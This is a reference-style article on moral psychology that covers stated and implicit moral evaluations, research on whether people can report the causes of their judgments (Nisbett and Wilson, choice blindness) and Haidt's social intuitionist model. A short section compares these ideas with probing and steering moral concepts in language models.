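# Stated moral principles, implicit evaluations and after-the-fact moral reasoning in people, and how far the comparison with language models holds

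## What are stated and implicit moral evaluations, and what would it mean for one to carry a moral concept?

Moral evaluation is the judging of acts, people and practices as right or wrong, good or bad. People do it aloud, as when they call a lie unforgivable or defend a friend who told one, and without words, in a flash of disgust or a moment's hesitation. For much of the twentieth century, moral psychology relied on spoken evaluations. Jean Piaget studied how children put moral rules into words, and Lawrence Kohlberg gave children and adults moral dilemmas and ranked the reasons they offered. Kohlberg described moral reasoning as "the conscious process of using ordinary moral language". Haidt (2001) quotes this description in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, but argues that such reasoning rarely causes moral judgments. If Kohlberg was right, we can find out what a person means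 by "wrong" by asking them.

Later research suggested that asking people about their moral views is not enough. What people say sometimes disagrees with their quick reactions, and they often cannot explain verdicts they are quite sure of. Strohminger, Caldwell and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit morality*, describe self-reports as the end product of many different processes, many of them unspoken, and say a complete account should cover them all. When the spoken and unspoken parts of a person's moral evaluation conflict, which better carries her moral concept, in the sense of playing the role that a concept like "wrong" plays for her? The labels "stated" and "implicit" are too coarse to answer this, because each covers several things that can vary separately.

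### What people put into words

A moral verdict is a judgment that a particular act or person is right, wrong, good or bad. Haidt defines moral judgments as evaluations of a person's actions or character against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. The definition is deliberately loose, so in a very health-conscious group, criticizing someone for eating a cheeseburger comes close to a moral judgment.

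A stated principle is a general moral rule that a person puts into words and endorses, such as "lying is wrong unless the truth would only hurt". A justification is the reason a person gives for a verdict, usually after reaching it. People confuse the two because they often justify a verdict by citing a principle. But a principle applies to every case of its kind, including cases the speaker has never considered, while a justification only has to support one verdict. Psychologists call a justification confabulation when it is sincere but false. Some people keep a verdict while admitting that they have no reason for it, which Haidt and his colleagues named moral dumbfounding.

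### What happens without words

A moral intuition is a verdict that appears in consciousness without awareness of the steps that led to it. Haidt's 2001 definition adds a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike. In a later version, which Payne and Cameron quote in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, Haidt and Bjorklund define the intuition as an evaluative feeling, perhaps only at the fringes of consciousness, and the moral judgment as the conscious belief that follows it. Under the earlier definition, a wince at what someone did is an intuition only if it includes the thought that something is wrong. Under the later one, the bad feeling is enough for an intuition, though it is not yet a judgment.

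Philosophers use "intuition" more widely than psychologists do, for any immediate, pretheoretical judgment about a case. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) gives the example of the judgment that slavery is immoral, which counts to some extent against any ethical theory that conflicts with it. Philosophers can write such a judgment down and argue from it, so it is as much a stated evaluation as an implicit one. From here on, "intuition" has the psychologists' narrower sense.

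A person can make an implicit evaluation without noticing it. *Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, 2016) defines it as an immediate, unintentional assessment of the wrongness of an action or person. It is unintentional in the strong sense that it can push a response in a direction the person is trying to avoid. Researchers infer it from speed or errors on an indirect measure, such as the Implicit Association Test, which compares how fast people sort words under different pairings of categories.

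In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) found that attitude researchers use "implicit" to mean measured indirectly, automatic, or built from associations, and shift between these meanings. They propose dropping the word. A milder remedy is to keep it but distinguish the evaluation from the test that elicits it, and make no assumption about whether the person is aware of the evaluation. Test performance also reflects more than the evaluation. In the model that Cameron and colleagues fit to their own task, a response can come from the unintended evaluation, from a successful effort to follow the instructions, or from a habit of answering "wrong".

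Nor is an implicit evaluation usually the reverse of what the person says. Nosek, in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, measured both kinds of preference for 57 pairs of objects in a large sample. The average correlation was .36, and it was positive and significant for 52 of the pairs. A correlation of that size means that the two measures share about 13 per cent of their variance. (These were preferences of many sorts, so the figure is only a rough guide to moral cases.)

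An operative principle, unlike a feeling or a fast response, is a rule that describes the pattern of a person's verdicts, whether or not the person can state it. The idea comes from linguistics. English speakers know that "Him loves her" is a bad sentence, but few can say why. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2006), in *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, call this knowledge operative, as opposed to expressed, and illustrate the contrast with baseball. A player may be able to say that a fly ball follows a parabola, but uses a different kind of knowledge to get to the right spot on the field. They suggest that some moral knowledge is operative in the same way.

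How much such a rule reveals about the mind is open to dispute. In the baseball case, Hauser, Young and Cushman conclude that the brain must be carrying out the relevant computations. In an experimental paper, the same three researchers (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) use "principle" for any single factor that consistently shifts verdicts when an experimenter varies it, and assume nothing about the mechanism. This second usage is safer, because a person's verdicts can fit a rule that their mind doesn't use, just as a fielder's path can fit an equation that the fielder's brain doesn't solve.

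### An invented case

In an invented example, Nora's friend Tom tells a host that dinner was wonderful, though it was dry and he left half of it. When someone asks Nora about this afterwards, she says Tom did nothing wrong, which is a verdict. She adds a justification, that the truth would have hurt the host for no purpose, and a stated principle, that white lies are generally fine. She is sincere in all three statements.

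Yet when Tom spoke, Nora winced, and for a second his remark struck her as shabby. That reaction was an intuition. A week later she does a timed sorting task, and she is slower to group pleasant words with people she knows to have told white lies than with people she knows to be truthful. From this the experimenter infers that she has a less favorable implicit evaluation of liars than of truthful people. Somebody has also kept a record of her verdicts on forty lies over the years. She excused nearly every lie that brought the liar nothing and condemned nearly every lie that brought the liar some advantage, however kindly the liar meant it. Her operative principle is that a lie is wrong when it benefits the liar, though she has never mentioned advantage and would be surprised to hear of it.

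None of this proves that Nora secretly thinks white lies are wrong. She may have winced out of embarrassment for the host. Her slow responses may come from a lifetime of hearing "liar" as an insult, and so reflect her culture more than Nora herself; Payne and Cameron discuss a similar objection to implicit measures of racial bias. Her forty verdicts support neither a blanket permission nor a blanket ban, but point to a third view that she has never considered.

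### Four tests of what carries a concept

The following four tests break the work of a moral concept into parts. They are this reference's own device and not an established instrument.

1. Sorting: does the state or output sort new cases as the concept does?
2. Consequences: does it produce further judgments and conduct?
3. Reasons: does it change when the facts or the reasons change?
4. Reflection: does the person stand by it after thinking it over?

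Philosophers have long linked having a concept to sorting things and drawing inferences. On the abilities view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the concept CAT might just be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many psychologists instead consider a concept a body of information, but one that people use for the same two purposes. Fodor rejects the whole approach in *Having Concepts*. He holds that having the concept CAT is being able to think about cats as such, and that no skill in sorting or inferring amounts to that.

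If Fodor is right, the four tests cannot define what it is to have a moral concept, but they can still provide evidence. Nora clearly has the concept of a wrongful lie, and the tests are evidence about which of her states carries it. We cannot start by assuming that a language model has such a concept, because that is part of what people disagree about.

Each test has a problem. Sorting needs an answer key. Cameron and colleagues can score accuracy because their task uses words like "murder" and "baking", which nearly everyone agrees about. There is no agreed key for white lies. The best substitute is probably Nora's own verdicts on the cases she feels surest about, but using them biases the test towards her stated evaluations.

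The consequences test may give different answers for different kinds of consequence. In early studies that Payne and Cameron review, White participants' scores on implicit tests predicted small behaviours towards a Black partner, such as eye contact, seating distance and speech errors. Their stated racial attitudes predicted how favourably they rated the partner, but not those behaviours. Both kinds of attitude therefore had effects, and which does better on the test depends on whether seating distance or a considered rating matters more.

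Some evidence suggests that implicit evaluations, and not only stated ones, can pass the reasons test. Kurdi, Krosch and Ferguson (2020), in *Implicit Evaluations of Perpetrators and Victims Reflect High-Level Reasoning*, found that implicit evaluations of wrongdoers reflected a hidden intent to harm even when no visible harm followed. Implicit evaluations of victims became more positive even though participants had learned about them in connection with bad events, which is the opposite of what mere association predicts. The journal article *Implicit evaluations of moral agents reflect intent and outcome* covers two studies with 826 participants, using the Implicit Association Test. Stated verdicts can also fail the test, as when a morally dumbfounded person keeps her verdict after every reason she offers has been refuted.

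Reflection tends to favour stated evaluations because people mostly reflect in words. It also may not reveal the attitude a person held beforehand, since Haidt cites evidence that making people search for reasons can temporarily change the attitude they are trying to explain. Philosophers disagree about how much authority reflection should have. Some locate the "true self" in the attitudes a person endorses on reflection, and others in the ones that arise spontaneously.

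A state can pass some of these tests and fail others, because they measure different things. The sorting and consequences tests concern what a state does, the reasons test concerns what can change it, and the reflection test concerns whether the person would endorse it. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to some 5,000 visitors to a website. The verdicts fitted the principle of double effect, under which harming one person for a greater good may be permissible when the harm is a foreseen side effect but not when it is the necessary means. Most participants gave no justification that could account for their own verdicts. The principle did well on the sorting test but could not yet pass the reflection test, because people cannot endorse a rule they have never put into words.

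Nora's case is similar. She endorses her stated principle, that white lies are fine, on reflection, but it sorts her verdicts poorly because it permits kindly meant but profitable lies, which she condemns. The rule about advantage sorts her verdicts much better, but nobody knows whether she would endorse it on reflection until someone shows her the record. She might say that advantage was what had bothered her all along, or she might find the rule petty and disown it, in which case the two tests would still give different results.

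### The same question for language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give one verdict in words while their internal states point to another. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that a model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. Its spoken verdict is the resulting text. For example, given "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a prompt from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), a model may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong". Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as "morally wrong", from the activations alone.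 Probes can pick up the wrong property: Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested some that told true sentences from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the sentences included negations. Steering means changing the activations during processing, for instance by adding a fixed list of numbers (a "direction") at one layer, to see how the output changes. Rewording the prompt is a different method, and *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) tests both on the same questionnaire. Steering builds on the hypothesis, set out in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), that models encode high-level concepts as directions of this kind. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing activations along moral directions reliably shifted the models' moral outputs.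 Roughly, a probe's accuracy bears on the sorting test, and the effect of steering bears on the consequences test. The question arises for AI because one way to give a system good aims is to point it at its own concept of goodness, and anyone who tries this has to read that concept from either the system's words or its activations.

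## Can people report what produced their judgments?

Nora said she excused Tom's lie because the truth would have hurt the host for no purpose. That may be a good reason, but it may not be what led her to excuse him. Most of us would assume that Nora can tell us what did. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s, mostly on judgments that have nothing to do with morality. Their findings differ a lot, in large part because they studied different judgments and asked different questions about them.

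### Stockings, accents and bystanders

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and evaluations. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when the interviewer asked for reasons. When the interviewer brought position up, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. (The position effect was an accident. The researchers had been trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, and failed.)

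Another of their studies came closer to moral evaluation, because it concerned opinions of a person. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him answer questions warmly, and half saw him come across as rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were practically the same in both versions. Yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating, so their opinion of the man must have affected their opinion of these traits. The students who saw the cold version reported the reverse, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

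Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that someone who overhears a stranger in distress is less likely to help when more people are present. Latané and Darley asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and they kept denying that the others had influenced them. Of all the evidence in the article, this bears most directly on moral conduct, and it also concerns an influence that people have a strong motive to deny.

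Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgments by applying a theory about what usually causes what, rather than by observing the causes. For example, a man asked why he enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there. On their account, he has probably asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there, without looking inward for what caused his own enjoyment.

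Such explanations are often true. If a stranger hits you, you will dislike him and be right about why. People go wrong when the real cause is something hardly anyone thinks of as a reason, such as an item's position on a table. The two researchers chose situations in which they expected participants to be wrong, and told their readers so. (They also admitted that most of their own guesses about what would influence people had been wrong.) The studies therefore show that errors happen, but not how common they are in ordinary life.

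### Strangers who guess as well

If people explain their judgments by applying a theory, a stranger with the same theory should explain those judgments equally well. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows, and the result became the main evidence in the 1977 article. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The file varied in whether the applicant was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her afterwards. Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant, how intelligent the applicant seemed, and how sympathetic and flexible the applicant would be with clients. Then the reader reported how each of the five factors had influenced each rating.

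Because the versions differed, the experimenters could measure how much each factor had actually shifted the ratings. They also recruited observers who never saw a file and only answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

| Judgment | Readers' reports against the real effects | Readers' reports against observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
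| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Readers' reports of what had influenced their ratings of intelligence matched the real effects, but so did observers' guesses (.98). On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects, and the observers' guesses were no more accurate. On all four judgments, the readers' reports agreed with the observers' guesses.

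Nisbett and Wilson drew a strict standard from this. A report, even a correct one, shows that someone is aware of a cause only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. By that standard, Nora's explanation of her verdict on Tom is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a stranger asked why someone might excuse a guest who praises a dry dinner would probably also say that the truth would only have hurt the host.

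### Objections to the comparison

The tie between readers and observers is less informative than it looks. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, both groups scored near the floor, so the tie can't show whether readers have an advantage on questions they are able to answer. On intelligence, both scored near the ceiling, which left readers almost no room to do better. Readers and observers also made the same mistakes, which is better evidence because shared mistakes suggest a shared source. But each correlation compares only five averages, one for each factor. Averaging also removes whatever an individual reader knew about how she differed from the others, which one would expect self-knowledge to include.

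In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's thesis. The objection has some merit. The 1977 article counts people as aware of a mental process only if they report it more accurately than observers can, but it also allows that people sometimes do better than observers because they know their own history and what they were attending to, without any access to the process itself. A defender of the thesis could explain almost any success this way. Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson define a cause in a way that makes it impossible for participants to know. In the stocking study, for example, the experimenters found the effect of position by combining many people's choices, but each shopper made only one choice and could not know what she would have picked from a different arrangement. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the data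 on the job applicant with what they considered the proper statistical tests, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and the comparison with observers confounded, since two people can reach the same answer by different routes. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that the problem was largely the questions people were asked. People can report what they were attending to at the time, but when asked about something they never attended to, such as an item's position on the table, they have to infer an answer because they have nothing to remember.

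The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is directed at the deciding itself, whereas the stockings experiment asked about the causes of the decision. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the weave of two pairs and then settled on one, yet have no idea why the last pair kept seeming better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to support moral justifications such as Nora's. When she says that she excused Tom because the truth would have hurt, she is making a claim about a cause.

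### Arguing for the view one has just rejected

Choice blindness experiments test whether people can lose track of a judgment itself, as well as the reasons for it. In the original 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other one. They missed 87 per cent of the swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Yet when the experimenters described the procedure and asked participants whether they would have noticed such a swap, the vast majority were confident that they would have, according to *This is the person you selected* (2014).

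Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral opinions. They recruited 160 people walking through a park to fill in a short survey. Participants rated twelve statements, on two pages attached to a clipboard, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of the 160, 81 rated general principles, for example that an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The other 79 rated issues from the Swedish news, for example whether large-scale government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

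Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper that covered statements with the opposite meaning. When the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there. A participant who had marked 8 beside "forbidden" would then turn back to find the 8 beside "permitted". The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter summed up each answer as a question of the form "so you do agree that...?".

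Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as noticed if the participant corrected the rating, wondered aloud about having misread the question, or claimed afterwards, even after the experimenter had revealed the trick, to have felt that something was wrong. They excluded cases where the participant had chosen the neutral midpoint, because reversing the statement there changes nothing. Even by this generous standard, participants noticed only 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, and 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal.

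The missed reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the 9-point scale, enough to turn fairly clear agreement into fairly clear disagreement. People caught more reversals of their more extreme ratings, but still missed 31.4 per cent of those at the very ends of the scale. Those who considered their moral opinions strong in general caught no more reversals than others.

Participants also argued for the reversed view. Three raters, who did not know the original ratings, read transcripts of the explanations and placed each speaker on the same 9-point scale. For accepted reversals, the raters' placements correlated .71 with the position the trick had given the participant. Fifty-three per cent of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original view so clearly that all three raters agreed. When people missed a reversal, they argued more strongly the more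 extreme it was.

### Why people accepted the reversals

It seems more likely that participants had attitudes of very different firmness than that many had no attitude and marked the scale more or less at random. Hall and colleagues disliked the second explanation because it implied that half the Swedish population had no real opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day. An unwelcome implication doesn't make an explanation false, but there is also some evidence against this one. If the ratings were noise, participants should not have noticed reversals of extreme ratings more often than reversals of moderate ones, but they did, although this may be partly because changing a 9 to a 1 is a bigger and more noticeable change than changing a 6 to a 4. Politically active participants also caught more reversals on current issues than on abstract principles. On a question such as whether society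 should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity, most people probably see something in both sides and could argue for either without inventing anything.

People might also miss a changed answer because they have forgotten the original. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, then showed them their ratings again, with three shifted by three points. Participants caught 40.5 per cent of the shifts. (The abstract gives roughly this figure as the share they missed, but the results make clear that it is the share they caught.) The researchers then told participants that some ratings had been changed, without saying which, and asked them to recall the originals. Participants recalled the exact rating for 46.2 per cent of the altered faces and 45.8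 per cent of the unaltered ones, and gave the false rating as their own less than 3 per cent of the time. A finer measure showed that recalled ratings drifted slightly towards the false ones. On the whole, though, the original judgments survived, even in people who had just justified different ones. This suggests that some of the participants in the park could have recovered their original opinion if someone had asked them to recall it. The evidence is limited, because liking a face is not a moral opinion, and people may give a face the same rating twice because they still feel the same about it, not because they remember the first rating.

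Participants may also have deferred to the sheet, or to the person holding it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Participants chose between photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the rejected picture as their choice, while a camera recorded the size of their pupils. In the first experiment they objected to 56 per cent of the swaps on the spot. Afterwards, looking at a sheet of all the pairs, they picked out more than four in five of the swaps they had not objected to. Their pupils had also widened at these swaps, a common sign of surprise. Some had thought they must have pressed the wrong key, while others took the wrong picture to be part of the experiment and went along with it. The researchers estimate that up to 80 per cent of participants had noticed at least some swaps without reporting them.

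Ten of the participants in the photograph experiment never objected to a swap, and eight of these said afterwards that they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen, knowing that it was not their choice. Confabulation has to be sincere, so a reason that someone makes up to keep an experiment going is not a confabulation. The fluent arguments that people in the park gave for the reversed opinion therefore do not prove that they had come to hold it.

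Still, the results with photographs can't fully explain the clipboard results. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces instead of colour photographs, participants could identify only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass, so the results depend heavily on the material. They also grant that their results may not fully apply to experiments with magic tricks. People can plausibly suspect a computer error, but they would find it hard to doubt a sheet of paper with their own marks on it. Hall and colleagues gave participants every chance to claim afterwards that they had noticed, but very few did, and most seemed surprised.

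People can defer without pretending, however. Someone who half remembers disagreeing, but sees agreement marked in her own hand, may sensibly trust the mark. In three experiments by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, as one would expect if trust was holding them back. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found no support for a general tendency to act on social demands as the cause, but a person doesn't have to be especially compliant to believe her own questionnaire. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) offers a similar explanation for a political version, in which false feedback on their survey answers made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates. The researchers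 think that voters treated the answers as their own behaviour and inferred the attitudes behind them. If so, people sometimes learn their opinions, as well as their reasons, by inference from what is in front of them.

Vranka and Bahník (2016), in *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?*, asked people to judge whether the behaviour in short descriptions was wrong, instead of whether they agreed with general statements, and later showed them the opposite answer as if it were their own. Half saw the false answer while rereading the description, and half only after rereading it. If a quick moral intuition comes first, as the social intuitionist model holds (examined in the next section), people who reread the description undisturbed should have had the intuition again and rejected the false answer more often. They rejected it no more often than the others. Hall and colleagues had already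 remarked that if people had moral gut feelings about the general statements in their study, the reversed versions should have felt wrong.

Together, the later tests support a mixture of explanations. Some participants probably noticed and kept quiet, and many more held their opinion weakly enough that a mark on paper could override it. Neither forgetting alone nor having no opinion at all explains the results well.

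### Choosing homes and films

The most careful recent evidence that people can report how they make choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. The paper mainly faults older studies for assuming that everyone chooses by weighing every feature and adding up the result. Many people take shortcuts, such as looking only at the feature they care about most, and a researcher who fits the wrong model to their choices will wrongly conclude that they misreport how they chose.

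Across five studies with 1,144 participants, some people made choices and others tried to work out how those choices had been made. Each person in the first group made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films to watch. Every option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, and the experimenters varied these from choice to choice. Afterwards, these participants reported how much weight they had put on each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, estimated the weights that best explained them, and compared these with the person's report.

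The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. The correlations for homes were high partly because about half the participants used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without such participants, the three correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, still far higher than the older literature suggests. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results, and their average prediction for the studies of homes was 0.44. Senior faculty predicted 0.32. Participants knew less about their method of choosing. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported, for every shortcut, whether they had used it, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

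Morris and colleagues also compared people's reports with observers' accounts, as Nisbett and Wilson had, but gave the observers more advantages. Each observer saw all 100 choices of one participant and earned more money for a more accurate account of that person's weights and shortcuts. The participants earned nothing for accuracy and still did better. Their average correlation for weights was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So they were doing more than applying a common theory or inferring their weights from their choices as an observer would. Observers who resembled the participant in background were no more accurate than the others. This is some evidence that participants weren't just relying on private theories about their own tastes, since observers from a similar background might partly share those theories.

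These results conflict with the stocking study less than they seem to. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the experimenters asked them about nine attributes that had been on the screen a hundred times. Someone could report those nine weights perfectly and never notice an effect of position. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) suggests that we fail to notice many mental processes only because our attention is elsewhere, much as people busy with another task can miss a gorilla walking through the scene. If that is right, warning people beforehand should improve their reports, except about processes they can't attend to. The evidence so far is mostly indirect and comes from therapy and meditation.

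These studies didn't involve moral judgments, so it's not obvious how far the results carry over to them. People are happy to list their reasons for renting a home, but they may be less willing to see that a wrongdoer's looks, or the advantage a liar gained, affected what they condemned. An equivalent moral experiment would show a participant a hundred pairs of lies, ask which lie in each pair was worse, and compare her account of what mattered with the pattern in her answers and with a paid observer's guess. She might do better than people did in the web study of moral dilemmas by Hauser and colleagues, where most gave no justification that fitted their own verdicts. That study asked an open question after a few cases, and a list of candidate factors may make self-knowledge much easier to express.

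### Causes, and sometimes verdicts

Nearly all of the sceptical evidence concerns people's reports of what caused their judgments, not their reports of the judgments themselves. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. They attributed the illusion of insight partly to people confusing this knowledge with knowledge of how they came to think as they do. The shoppers, for example, did judge the last pair of stockings to be the best. Nora's statement that Tom did nothing wrong is therefore much better evidence of what she thinks than her explanation is of why she thinks it.

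The reliability of the second statement depends on what caused the judgment. Cultures teach people which considerations ought to settle a moral question, and a person who judges by those considerations will tend to explain her judgment accurately, whether or not she observed anything in herself. Her explanation will fail when she was moved by something nobody counts as a moral reason, such as the presence of other bystanders in Latané and Darley's experiments. Her confidence won't help to tell these cases apart. In the studies of homes and films, people's ratings of their own insight did not predict their accuracy, just as professing a strong conviction did not protect anyone in the park.

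Choice blindness extends the doubt to verdicts. As far as anyone can tell, the people in the park reported their opinions accurately the first time but then failed to hold on to them. That is a problem for the reflection test, because many participants read a moral principle aloud, thought of reasons for it and defended it to a stranger, minutes after they had rejected it. Someone who reflects only once can evidently endorse whichever version is on the page. Verdicts that a person gives repeatedly, on different cases and without seeing her earlier answers, would be much harder to produce in this way.

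## Does moral judgment start with intuition, with reasoning only afterwards?

In 2001 Jonathan Haidt extended Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions about judgments in general to morality, arguing that the reasons people give for a moral verdict may have had little to do with how they reached it. In his social intuitionist model, moral intuitions cause most verdicts, and reasoning comes afterwards, when needed.

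Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms information about people in order to reach a moral verdict. It proceeds in steps, at least some of which the person takes knowingly and on purpose. An intuition comes to mind without any such steps. Haidt counts intuition as a kind of cognition too, so he warns against treating this as a contrast between emotion and thought. His warning affects what the disgust experiments described below can prove.

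### The six links

The model consists of six processes, which Haidt calls links. Suppose Nora hears that her neighbour Ines has read her teenage son's diary.

1. Intuitive judgment: it strikes Nora at once as wrong.
2. Post hoc reasoning: her husband asks why, and she looks for reasons to support the verdict she already has, such as the boy's right to privacy.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she puts these reasons to her husband. If they change his mind, they do so by triggering a new intuition in him, perhaps by reminding him of being sixteen, and not by the force of their logic.
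4. Social persuasion: a friend who hears only that Nora disapproves begins to disapprove too.
5. Reasoned judgment: Nora works out from a principle about parents' duties that Ines acted rightly, and overrides her first reaction. This should be rare, and happen mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare.
6. Private reflection: Nora imagines being Ines and fearing that her son is in danger. This gives her a second intuition, which contradicts the first. She goes with the stronger one, or uses a rule to choose between them.

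The core of Haidt's model consists of intuitive judgment, post hoc reasoning and two kinds of persuasion. Within this core, reasoning changes only other people's judgments. Haidt differs from Kohlberg in claiming that people seldom use private reasoning to question their own.

### The case against private reasoning

One of Haidt's four arguments is that people evaluate almost everything automatically. A pleasant or unpleasant word, shown for an instant, changes how long people take to evaluate whatever comes next. People who watch someone for five seconds form nearly the same impressions as they would after watching for much longer, and they tend to credit attractive people with kindness and good character. So people do make fast evaluations, some of them about moral traits, but this evidence alone doesn't show that these evaluations also settle people's verdicts on a case as complicated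 as Ines and the diary.

Haidt also argues that when people do reason, they reason like lawyers defending a client. In one experiment, students with strong opinions about the death penalty accepted research that supported their view and scrutinized research that didn't. In another, people who were about to discuss an issue with someone whose opinion they knew shifted their own opinion towards that person's beforehand. Haidt grants that reasoning can be even-handed when a person has time, wants to be accurate, and has no verdict to defend or relationship to protect. He thinks these conditions are common in studies of hypothetical dilemmas but rare when people gossip or quarrel.

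The most direct argument about justifications uses evidence from children. Young children often say that an act is wrong because the person will get punished, and Kohlberg took this to be how they reasoned. But Elliot Turiel showed that young children also call hitting and hair-pulling wrong whether or not anyone is punished, and other researchers found that they say so even if adults order the act. So the children can't have been judging acts by whether they are punished. Haidt concludes that decades of interviews may have recorded which reasons each age group and culture finds acceptable, rather than what produced people's verdicts. This is good evidence because it checks the stated reason against verdicts on other cases, but it doesn't rule out that the children reasoned in some other way.

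The remaining argument is about behaviour. Once researchers control for intelligence, scores on tests of moral reasoning are only weakly and inconsistently related to how people behave. Psychopaths know the rules and can foresee the harm they will do, but don't care about it. Patients with damage to an area of the frontal cortex behind the bridge of the nose still know moral rules, but they lose much of their emotional response and make disastrous decisions. This is better evidence about what moves people to act than about what produces their moral judgments. By Haidt's own account, these patients do normally on hypothetical moral dilemmas, which if anything suggests that people can still make moral judgments after losing much of their emotional response.

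Most of his evidence came from research outside morality, and he presented the model only as a plausible alternative. He also meant it to describe how people make moral judgments, not to argue that they should trust their intuitions, which often lead to bad results in public policy.

### A conscious verdict with hidden causes

In this model, Nora knows what she thinks of Ines, because her intuition is a conscious verdict and only the process behind it is hidden from her. Like Nisbett and Wilson's findings, the model casts much more doubt on her explanation of the verdict than on the verdict itself.

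There are two exceptions. Someone who reasons her way to a verdict against a strong intuition may state that verdict while still having the intuition, which is called a dual attitude. And in a formal interview, searching for reasons may temporarily shift the verdict a person gives. In both cases people answer after reasoning, so on this view a quick, unforced answer would usually be the best evidence of a person's moral opinion.

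Haidt describes a moral intuition as the automatic output of a largely unconscious set of linked moral concepts, which people develop by taking part in their culture's practices. His example is Minoura's study of Japanese children who spent a few years in California. Those who were there between the ages of 9 and 15 came to feel as Americans do about problems with friends. Those who arrived later could state the American norms, but the norms never became automatic or felt self-evidently right. A late arrival could still pass the sorting test by applying the rules she had learned, but she would feel and act differently from the younger group when nobody had prompted her to think of a rule.

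### Can a stray feeling change a verdict?

Much of the evidence that feelings drive moral verdicts is correlational. Haidt, Koller and Dias studied offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and found that whether people would be bothered to see an act predicted their condemnation of it better than whether they thought it did harm. But people may be bothered by an act because they think it is wrong. To find out which comes first, an experimenter has to change the feeling while keeping the act the same.

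Disgust suits this purpose because filth and decay disgust people even when nobody has done anything wrong, whereas anger usually includes the thought that someone has (Landy and Goodwin, 2015, *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*). In the earliest experiment of this kind, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants then read short stories about wrongdoing and condemned the same behaviour more severely when the story contained their word.

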